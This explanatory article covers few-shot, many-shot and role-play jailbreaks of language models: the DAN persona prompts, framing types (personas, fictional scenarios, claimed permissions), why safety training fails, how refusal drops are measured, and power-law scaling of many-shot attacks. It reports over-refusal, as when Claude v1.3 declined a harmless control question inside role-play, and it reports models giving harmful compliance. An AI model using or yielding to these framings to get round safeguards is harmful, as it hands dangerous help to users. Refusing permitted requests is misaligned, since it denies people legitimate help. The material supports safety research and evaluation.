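# Few-shot and role-play jailbreaks: how surrounding context lowers refusal rates in language models

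## What are few-shot and role-play jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its training would normally lead it to refuse. In a few-shot jailbreak, the user writes a few exchanges in which an assistant answers requests it should decline, then adds the real request. Role-play jailbreaks ask the model to speak as a character, or set the request inside a story or an exercise. Some other jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher or attach a string of odd characters found by computer search. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) point out in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that the harmful request can stay in plain view in a role-play jailbreak. Only the text around it changes, yet the refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines) goes down.

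### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, developers teach a language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of books, web pages and code by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no consistent manner of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes the simplest way to make an assistant from such a model, which is to write the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's next turn. An early version from 2021 used few-shot prompting, a technique later used in jailbreaks. It placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question.

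Post-training, the stage after pretraining, teaches the model to behave like an assistant without such examples. Developers train the model on good sample answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also gather judgements, from people or other models, about which answers are better, and adjust the weights to make the better kind more probable (preference optimisation and reinforcement learning). For a harmful request, the better answer is usually a refusal. The model has no separate mechanism for blocking requests; a refusal is text that post-training has made very probable after certain requests. Companies often add filters that screen inputs and outputs, but those are outside the model.

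A model's context is the text it reads before answering. Its context window is the most it can read at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that context windows grew over the course of 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million. In a chat product, the context usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever runs the product, followed by the conversation so far and the user's newest message. A chat template uses a fixed set of marker tokens to show where each speaker's text starts and ends and where the answer should begin.

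The model processes all of this as one sequence. If *x* is the request and *c* is everything before it, the answer comes from the probability distribution P(answer | *c*, *x*). Changing *c* changes the distribution, even if *x* stays the same. Post-training teaches models to rank the sources of their instructions. The first Model Spec, OpenAI's 2024 document on how its models should behave, places a developer's message above a user's when the two conflict, and in March 2026 OpenAI still described this "Chain of Command" as the core of the document. But the ranking is a learned tendency too, and lower-ranked text still affects the answer.

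Examples in the context influence a model especially strongly because of in-context learning, in which the model adapts to examples in its input with no change to its weights. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this process formally. The context holds *k* pairs of inputs and answers, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ), called demonstrations or shots, followed by a new input. The model learns the mapping *f* for which *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and applies it to the new input. For example, a model given three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word, will typically translate the fourth without being asked.

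### Four types of framing

Suppose a recipe site runs an assistant with instructions in its system prompt to answer questions about cooking and decline all others. A user asks how to fix a punctured bicycle tyre, and the assistant declines. The user then asks the same question with different text around it.

One way is to paste in several example exchanges in which the assistant answers questions about gardening, chess and income tax, and then ask about the tyre. The user wrote both sides of these exchanges, but they still set up a pattern in which this assistant answers off-topic questions, and the continuation that best fits the pattern is another answer.

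The user could instead give the model a persona, meaning a character or professional role to adopt, such as a bicycle mechanic. A mechanic would know how to mend a tyre, so staying in character means explaining how to do it.

A fictional or hypothetical scenario changes the situation without changing the assistant's persona. For example, a user might write a story in which a cook gets a puncture on the way to market, then ask the assistant to write the next paragraph, which has to show her fixing it. Games, thought experiments and training exercises work the same way.

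The user may also claim a purpose or a permission. For example, they may say that they deliver the site's groceries by bicycle, or that the owner has allowed repair questions this week. Either claim could be true, and the model usually can't check.

The tyre question is harmless, and the model refuses it because of one line in a system prompt, whereas it has had a good deal of training to refuse dangerous requests. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, would still count getting an answer to it as a full jailbreak, because they define a jailbreak as making the model depart from what the developer intended. Their own example is a user who gets an English-to-Spanish translation app to produce Hindi. Studies of refusal mostly use the term for harmful requests, which is the narrower sense given at the outset.

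Jailbreaks often combine these types. Text placed around an unchanged request is called a wrapper, and Chowdhury and colleagues divide role-play wrappers into a persona, a scenario and response instructions, which govern the form of the answer. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and often combined several techniques.

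### Why developers cannot simply ban them

Both framings are also normal ways to instruct a model. Programmers use demonstrations to show the format they want. Teachers and companies assign roles. In one example in the 2024 Model Spec, a developer tells the model to play a maths tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old's algebra class. Some developers train their models specifically to stay in character, so a rule against personas would remove a feature they worked to build.

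Claimed purposes are even harder to judge, because honest and dishonest users can write the same sentence. In another of the Model Spec's examples, a user who claims to run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. The ideal response lists some common ones, and a refusal is marked as wrong. OpenAI accepts that a thief could ask the same question, and treats that case as misuse by a person, which its usage policies cover, rather than as a fault in the model.

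Filtering by meaning also has trouble separating jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by semantic similarity, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. Anil and colleagues found that harmful and harmless demonstrations both become more effective as their number grows, following the same kind of mathematical curve. They infer that one mechanism may underlie both, in which case blocking harmful demonstrations could damage a model's ability to learn from any examples.

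### From DAN to the first studies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, according to a CNBC report relayed by Neowin, Reddit users wrote a persona for it called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". DAN was supposedly a second chatbot that didn't have to follow ChatGPT's rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes a 22-year-old college student who asked ChatGPT to take on the persona and got it to give an opinion on Adolf Hitler, which it would ordinarily have declined to do.

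Imitations followed quickly. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts they had collected by similarity of wording and found 131 families, most of them tiny. The earliest and most widely spread of the large families consisted of the original DAN prompt and its near copies. Prompts in other large families said the model was in a special developer mode, built a fictional world, demanded answers in narrative form, or declared the conversation exempt from the usual ethical rules. By the end of 2023, personas, scenarios and claimed permissions were all in use. Most of the people behind these prompts seem to have been amateurs, since nearly four in five of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once.

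Fortune (2023) reported in April that users were trading prompts through a site called Jailbreak Chat. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. OpenAI was also patching its models against jailbreaks. The DAN family of prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, and about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested against the 6 November version of ChatGPT succeeded on fewer than 10% of the forbidden questions. However, lightly reworded versions of the most effective prompts did better than the originals, so the protection depended partly on wording.

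Few-shot jailbreaks came from research papers. In May 2023 Rao and colleagues included "few-shot hacking" in a taxonomy of attacks. It uses misleading examples, such as sentences with the wrong labels, to change how the model interprets its task. That October Wei and colleagues reported that a modest number of harmful demonstrations raised harmful compliance in all four models they tested, even when the demonstrations and the request were about different subjects. They also found that one or two demonstrations of an assistant refusing harmful requests made the models harder to jailbreak by other methods, which suggests that context can make a model more or less cautious. Many-shot jailbreaking, which extends the technique to dozens or hundreds of demonstrations, became possible only with longer context windows.

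### Two explanations

The most influential account of why these jailbreaks work is *Jailbroken*, published in July 2023 by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (a different Wei from the one cited earlier). They tested 30 prompting methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming (deliberate searches for failures), and labelled the responses by hand. They proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

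They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. DAN does this with detailed instructions for playing the character and a fixed opening for each answer in DAN's name. To refuse, the model would have to disobey those instructions. It would also have to drop DAN's voice partway through the answer, and such abrupt reversals are rare in its training text. Demonstrations fit the same account, since a
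 series of answered requests makes another answer the more likely continuation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also puts claims such as "for research" in this category, on the ground that they give helpfulness more weight relative to safety.

If competing objectives explain these jailbreaks, the content of the surrounding instructions should matter, not just their presence. Wei and colleagues tested this with instructions that ruled out the usual forms of refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the harmful requests under those instructions, compared with 3% with no wrapper. When the researchers inverted the instructions to invite the usual forms of refusal, compliance fell to zero. If this explanation is right, making models larger will not fix the problem, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. Wei and colleagues cite the published training objective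 of InstructGPT, which they say GPT-4 builds on. That objective rewards preferred answers but also penalises drift from the pretrained model and poor prediction of pretraining text, so it involves some trade-off against safety from the start.

The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms in which it never learned to refuse them. The paper's clearest example is encoded text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests written in a particular encoding, whereas GPT-4 could and complied with about a third of them. Mismatched generalisation therefore predicts that refusals will fail most often for requests in forms that safety training did not cover, that more capable models will become vulnerable in new ways as they learn to read more kinds of text, and that training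 against one framing will leave models vulnerable to the others.

Claude v1.3 is a partial test of that last point, because Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The most effective role-play prompt got GPT-4 to comply with 75% of the requests, but Claude complied with none. The paper reports that every role-play attack on Claude failed, although its own results show one developer-mode prompt succeeding on 9% of requests. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other method succeeded. Under the role-play prompts, Claude refused even a harmless control question. This is an early example of over-refusal, the refusal of something harmless, and it suggests that Claude had learned to reject the role-play framing without weighing the request inside it.

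Both explanations can apply to the same prompt. A DAN prompt's instructions compete with safety training, and its elaborate fiction may resemble little in the safety training data. Neither explanation can be used to predict how much a given wrapper will lower the refusal rate. They also imply different remedies. Safety training on a wide enough range of framings would fix the problem if gaps in coverage were the only cause, but it would help only up to a point if the objectives themselves conflict. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for these failures were insufficiently understood.

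## How is a drop in refusals measured?

In the basic test, a researcher sends a model a harmful request on its own, sends the same request inside a wrapper, and checks whether the model refuses each time. The model version, the system prompt and the settings that control the output's randomness have to stay the same. Each request also starts a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Models refuse some requests far more readily than others, so researchers repeat the comparison over a large set of requests.

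MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has built a public test on this design. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports the result as a "Resilience Gap", the share of safe responses without the attack minus the share under attack. A model that responds safely to 95% of the requests when they are asked plainly and 80% when they are placed inside jailbreaks has a gap of 15 percentage points.

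A fuller test adds a harmless request that resembles the harmful one in subject and form. If the harmful request is to write a scam email, the harmless one might be to write an ordinary payment reminder. The researcher also sends the harmless request with and without the wrapper. If the model refuses to write the payment reminder only when the request is inside the wrapper, it is reacting to the wrapper rather than to any harm. Claude v1.3 reacted this way to role-play in the tests by Wei and colleagues. If the model writes a poor reminder inside the wrapper, the wrapper may be confusing it, and a low rate of harmful answers is then weak evidence of caution.

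The length of added text can also change a model's answer, whatever the text says. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, compared harmful demonstrations with harmless ones and cut every demonstration to 2,000 characters to reduce the effect of length differences.

### Refusals, answers and useful answers

A response counts as harmful compliance only if it gives the harmful help requested, so not every response without a refusal qualifies. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a person or model that labels responses) counts the jailbreak as successful. The rate therefore depends on the criteria the judge uses.

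An invented example shows how much the attack success rate depends on what counts as a success. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests on their own and 20 of them inside a wrapper. The refusal rate has fallen by 70 points, but only 30 of the 80 non-refusals contain useful harmful help. The other 50 are vague, wrong or off topic, or they stay in character without answering. The attack success rate is 80% if every non-refusal counts as a success and 30% if only useful harmful help does. Dai and Patel's "compliance rate" counts every non-refusal, since they define it as one minus the refusal rate.

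Even the 30% may overstate the wrapper's effect, because the model did not refuse 10 of the requests without the wrapper. The wrapper added between 20 and 30 useful harmful answers, depending on how many of those 10 responses were already useful. Refusal counts don't measure usefulness, so the judge has to assess it both with and without the wrapper.

None of these figures measures over-refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both kinds of error when comparing ways of prompting a model. With a prompt that invoked explicit values, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with only 5% of harmful requests but refused about a third of harmless ones. GPT-4.1, given a role to play, complied with 30% of harmful requests and refused 3% of harmless ones. Which result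 is better depends on how much weight is given to wrongly refusing a user compared with wrongly helping one. The index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones, so its score assumes a particular weighting of the two.

### Changes too small to see in the answers

A wrapper can make a harmful reply much more likely even if none appears in testing. If it raises the chance of a particular harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test that samples 100 answers will probably not record that reply, with or without the wrapper.

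Log-probabilities can detect the change. The researcher picks a reply *y* in advance and has the model process it as though it were the model's own answer, then reads off the probability that the model gave to each token. With *c* for the context and *x* for the request, as before, the log-probability of the whole reply is a sum over its tokens:

log P(*y* | *c*, *x*) = Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *c*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

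Researchers usually report the logarithm of a reply's probability with the sign reversed, so a lower number means a more likely reply. If the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the number falls from 13.8 to 6.9 (using natural logarithms). Anil and colleagues used this measure in their work on many-shot jailbreaking, where the effect of adding demonstrations is visible well before the model starts to comply.

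The method needs access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their closed models. It also tests only one wording, and a model might give the same help in words that the researcher didn't test. A pirate persona will make any reply in pirate slang more probable, whether or not the reply is harmful. A partial remedy is to score a typical refusal as well and track the difference between the two log-probabilities. Long replies have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the comparison should use the same reply in each context. A harmful reply may become more probable and still be very rare, so the measure can't replace counting actual answers.

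### Asking more than once

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a user who gets a refusal can ask again and may get a different response. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. For *N* independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

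That calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of succeeding. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) applies the formula to each request separately and then averages the results, because some requests are much harder to unlock than others. Suppose five requests in a hundred succeed every time and the other 95 never do. The average success rate is then 5% after one try and still 5% after 20. If half the requests have a 10% chance per try and half have none, the average is again 5% for one try, but it rises to 44% after 20. With independent tries, a single-try average of 5% can give at most 64% after 20 tries, and it will usually give less.

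Comparing studies that allow different numbers of tries can be badly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method had produced 392 responses to each request, and the study judged the most promising one. The second had produced only one response. If each try had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

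Researchers have tested how often repetition alone succeeds, without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods, unaltered, 50 times to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model with about the same number of tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that gets many tries should at least have to beat the plain request given the same number.

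Whether to measure one attempt or many depends on the type of user. A single attempt better represents someone who pastes in a prompt out of curiosity, while a determined attacker will keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

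### Test sets and judges

Most studies take their harmful requests from existing collections. Dai and Patel, for example, pooled 1,404 of them from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the test set of WildGuard, all published in 2024. Each of these projects also supplies a judge, as does StrongREJECT, from the same year. The judges look for different things:

| Project | What the judge assesses | What counts as success |
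| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | Whether the response carries out the harmful behaviour requested | A real instance of the behaviour; a willing tone isn't enough |
| SORRY-Bench | Whether the response fulfils an unsafe instruction or declines it | Fulfilment |
| WildGuard | Whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether it is a refusal | Depends on which of the three labels a study uses |
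| StrongREJECT | Whether the model refused, and how specific and convincing the answer is | No single threshold; each response gets a score from 0 to 1 |

Dai and Patel used WildGuard's refusal label. Had they used its label for harmful responses, the same answers could have produced a lower figure.

StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero. For any other response, it averages the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the invented example, if the 30 useful answers scored 0.9 each and the 50 useless ones 0.1, the average over all 100 requests would be 0.32. That is much closer to the 30% rate of harmful compliance than to the 80% of requests that weren't refused. But the average could also be 0.32 if 64 mediocre answers scored 0.5 each and the other 36 requests were refused, which might pose a different level of danger.

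The MLCommons benchmark takes its baseline from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety test. MLCommons uses 1,200 public prompts across twelve categories of risk, and the same group of models judges the responses with and without the attack. Goel and colleagues say that the consortium sets the judges' thresholds mainly to avoid passing a harmful response as safe. As a result, some safe responses will count as violations. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack than without it.

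### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't establish that its comparisons between models are fair. In one example, two models both comply half the time, and a judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge recognises 90% of compliant responses but also labels 30% of non-compliant ones as compliant, so it reports a compliance rate of 60%. For the second model, those rates are 76% and 16%, so it reports 46%.

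The same problem can arise between the two halves of a paired test. If the judge's error rates stay constant, they shrink the measured difference to the true difference multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With rates of 90% and 10%, a true rise of 25 points would appear as 20. But a wrapper changes what answers look like. A judge might mistake a fictional villain's menacing speech for real help even though it contains no useful information. False positives would then increase only in the wrapper condition, creating an apparent effect where there is none.

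Judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which two judges, one using fixed rules and the other using GPT-4, often marked as harmful. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

To check their automated judges, Thomas and colleagues had human reviewers audit 1,413 of 8,559 responses, chosen because the judges disagreed or the case looked unusual. The reviewers overruled the model judge in 26.1% of the audited cases. Many of these were responses that opened with a refusal but then gave usable help, and others were refusals of legitimate security work. Because the reviewers looked mostly at difficult cases, 26.1% is too high as an overall error rate. The paper also reports that the model judge agreed with 95.8% of the final labels, but this is probably too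 favourable, since it is about the figure one would get by assuming the judge was right on every response that wasn't audited.

Doubts of this kind shaped the latest version of the MLCommons benchmark. Goel and colleagues had planned a full version 1.0 for early 2026, but in February the consortium released version 0.7, which contains a method and no scores. MLCommons (2026) states that "This is not a Benchmark release". Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, explain that publishing comparisons could mislead because they didn't yet know how reliable the judges were for each type of attack. Their method assigns each jailbreak to exactly one category based on how it works, so that future studies can check the judge separately on each category, such as role-play or encoded text.

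### Are the answers any good?

Even a correct label of harmful compliance leaves open how useful the answer is. Judging a weapon design takes expertise that most human judges lack, and model judges may lack it too. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They first made models refuse these questions, either through the system prompt or through further training, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

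jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only questions the model didn't refuse. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% once jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

In another version of the test, the researchers reworded maths problems to involve harmful subjects, so that the model's own safety training would cause the refusals. Because the rewording might also have made the problems harder, they wrote a second version with harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could still solve in that form.

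The loss of accuracy varied widely between methods that were about equally good at preventing refusals. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest loss, up to 92% on maths, came from methods in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, often by adding fiction or role-play. A method can therefore prevent most refusals and still produce mostly wrong answers.

More capable models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using multiple-choice biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Role-play and similar wrappers generally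 reduced accuracy by less than 10% on every model from Sonnet 4 upwards.

These figures are closer to what a persistent attacker would get than to a typical result, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result. A distracting prompt also hurts performance less on multiple-choice questions than on long tasks. The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average. Still, a role-play wrapper probably does little to spoil a capable model's answers to ordinary questions, and developers shouldn't count on it to do so.

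Some proposals would include usefulness in the industry's jailbreak ratings. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to grade jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

### What else can distort the result

Some requests used to test jailbreaks are harmless. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. In the original study, models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without a jailbreak, and more than 80% in some categories. If a model already answers a request without a jailbreak,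 its answer with one is not evidence that the jailbreak wrapper lowered refusals.

Researchers can limit the test to requests that the model refuses without any added context. They need to send each plain request several times to establish this, because a model that answers a request one time in five will still refuse it on most first tries. If it later answers that request inside a few-shot or role-play prompt, the answer could be due to chance.

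A researcher who replaces the usual instructions in the system prompt with a persona also removes whatever those instructions said about safety, perhaps without intending to. Keeping the original instructions in both conditions, with and without the persona, avoids this. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt as part of the system under test, so a success rate measured with one system prompt doesn't automatically apply to the same model with another.

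The choice of jailbreaks matters as much as the choice of requests. Maple and colleagues note that well-known role-play templates tend to dominate informal collections. If a later collection contains fewer of them, an unchanged model could appear to have improved or worsened.

Published prompts also become less useful over time, because developers can train models to refuse them while close variants, like the reworded prompts in the tests by Shen and colleagues, still work. MLCommons keeps a hidden set of prompts for its general safety test, but it took the prompts for version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark from the practice set that developers can use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop them from entering training data. However, outsiders can't inspect requests that are kept secret, and Chouldechova and colleagues found the one about dating apps by reading a public set.

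## How do refusals change as harmful demonstrations are added?

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., NeurIPS 2024) showed that on some models, harmful demonstrations have almost no effect until there are dozens of them. Five demonstrations did not get Claude 2.0 to comply with harmful requests, but 256 did so consistently. The study also covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All five models date from 2023, so the results are a better guide to how the effect grows than to how large it is today.

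### From 5 demonstrations to 256

The researchers sent each invented dialogue as a single message ending with the real request. They varied the number of demonstrations but kept the final requests the same. Claude 2.0 itself judged the responses, using about a dozen labelled examples, and agreed with about 98% of 2,000 labels assigned by hand. The basic method requires API access, because ChatGPT and Claude's chat app did not let users insert an invented history.

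The share of harmful responses from Claude 2.0 rose in all four categories of request:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The rates of harmful answers were still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens long. But even with 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answer to about three in five of the violent or hateful requests.

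Other behaviours took fewer demonstrations. In one test with harmless questions, about eight demonstrations of an assistant insulting the user were enough to make Claude 2.0 reply with insults more than half the time. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, all five models gave the harmful answer almost every time after more than 128 demonstrations. These one-word answers contain no dangerous information, so they are weaker evidence of how models respond to requests for harmful help.

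Another part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code and 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best other method that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 had a 2% success rate. The team also took its demonstrations from HarmBench, which has few distinct requests in some categories, and suspects that this made the attack look weaker than it is.

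### A power law

The log-probabilities of harmful replies, which Anil and colleagues also measured, followed a simple curve:

−E[log P(harmful reply | *n* demonstrations)] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The left side is the reply's negative log-probability, averaged over many requests, so a lower value means a more likely reply. On the right, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and *K* is the floor that the curve approaches but never reaches as *n* grows. *C* is the curve's height above that floor when there is one demonstration, and the exponent *α* controls how quickly the curve falls as *n* grows.

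This relationship is a power law. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms gives log(value) = log *C* − *α* log *n*, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *C* sets the line's starting height, and *α* sets its slope. When the researchers changed the format of the dialogue, the line moved up or down but kept roughly the same slope.

An invented example shows why the slope matters more. Take one request with a short, fixed harmful reply, and let *K* be zero. If *C* is 8 and *α* is 0.5, the value after 64 demonstrations is 8 ÷ √64, which is 1. A value of 1 means that the reply has a probability of about 37%. Changing *C* or *α* moves that point:

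| Change | *C* | *α* | Probability of the reply after 1 demonstration | Demonstrations needed to reach a value of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 0.5 | About 1 in 3,000 | 64 |
| Double *C* | 16 | 0.5 | About 1 in 9 million | 256 |
| Halve *α* | 8 | 0.25 | About 1 in 3,000 | 4,096 |

In a test with one demonstration, doubling *C* would make the harmful reply about 3,000 times rarer, but an attacker could cancel this improvement by using four times as many demonstrations. Halving *α* would not change the result of that test, but the attacker would need 64 times as many demonstrations. In general, the number needed to reach a value *v* is (*C*/*v*)^(1/*α*), which is finite for any *C* but grows without limit as *α* approaches zero. Raising the floor *K* to 5 would also work, because the reply's probability could then never exceed about 0.7%.

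In the same study, further safety training raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged, so the jailbreak needed more demonstrations but still worked.

A higher intercept postpones the jailbreak, and Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a product with a limited context window. The demonstrations in their study averaged roughly 300 tokens each, so 4,096 of them would take up more than a million tokens, and a window of 128,000 tokens would hold only about 400. But the researchers worry that windows keep growing and that attackers can combine methods. Adding a second type of jailbreak to the demonstrations made harmful responses more likely at every length they tested.

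The curve tracks exact wordings, so it can't be read directly as a success rate. For answers of several sentences, the measured values were in the hundreds even when the model often complied. To forecast how many demonstrations will produce a given rate of harmful compliance, a researcher has to work out how the measured values relate to that rate for each type of request.

### Larger models and unrelated topics

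Larger models needed fewer demonstrations. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and found that the larger ones had larger exponents. Larger models are often better at learning from examples in general, so the researchers expected the problem to get worse as models grew.

The paper's appendix makes the role of model size less clear. It describes an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). A formula with the same exponent for every size fitted these models well on two harmless benchmarks, but not on the test of psychopathic answers. In that formula, a larger model starts from a lower value but gains no more from each added demonstration. Larger models need fewer demonstrations whether or not the exponent is the same for every size, but it remains uncertain whether they also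 learn faster from them.

The demonstrations don't have to cover the subject of the final request. When the request was about deception, demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as ones that included it, though demonstrations from only the discrimination category failed. Across all four categories, leaving out the matching subject usually made the attack somewhat less effective, but it still succeeded more often as demonstrations were added. A defence that looks only for examples resembling the final request would therefore miss some attacks.

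*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did not find the same benefit from variety. In Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, a mixed set of demonstrations had no consistent advantage over sets on single topics. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference. They took theirs from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. Demonstrations that were already in a model's training data may have less effect than new ones, but neither study tested this.

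### The same curve on harmless tasks

The researchers also gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 six harmless benchmarks, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense, and the results followed the same kind of curve. The similarity supports the idea of a shared mechanism but doesn't prove it, because different processes can produce the same curve.

The researchers described two processes that could produce the same curve. In their simplified mathematical model, one component averages information from all the demonstrations. The average becomes less noisy as demonstrations accumulate, and the remaining gap in performance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The second process involves the weight that models typically give to the marker at the very start of a text. That weight shrinks as the text gets longer, which also produces a term proportional to 1/*n*, so the curve alone doesn't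 show which process is at work.

Other formulas fit just as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the idea that a model updates the odds of competing hypotheses about what kind of text it is reading. Suppose the odds are initially a million to one against the hypothesis "this assistant answers harmful requests", and each demonstration is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each demonstration then halves the odds against the hypothesis, so they are about a thousand to one after 10 and roughly even after 20. If training had made the initial odds a billion to one against, reaching even odds would take only about 10 more demonstrations.

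Arora and colleagues fitted this formula and three others, including the power law, to seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included a many-shot jailbreaking test. The four formulas' average errors were all between 16.0% and 16.8% of the mean value, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore don't claim to have shown that models reason in this way.

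The choice of formula matters more for prediction. In an experiment on small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The error was 4.9% for their own formula and 6.2% for the power law, but 11.4% for a modified power law with an extra parameter. A forecast of a model's behavior with 1,000 demonstrations, based on tests with 50, could therefore depend heavily on the formula used.

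The two approaches do agree about training. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning (a form of post-training) and found that the tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still brought the behaviour back. In power-law terms, this again resembles a change in the intercept with little change in the slope.

### Newer models

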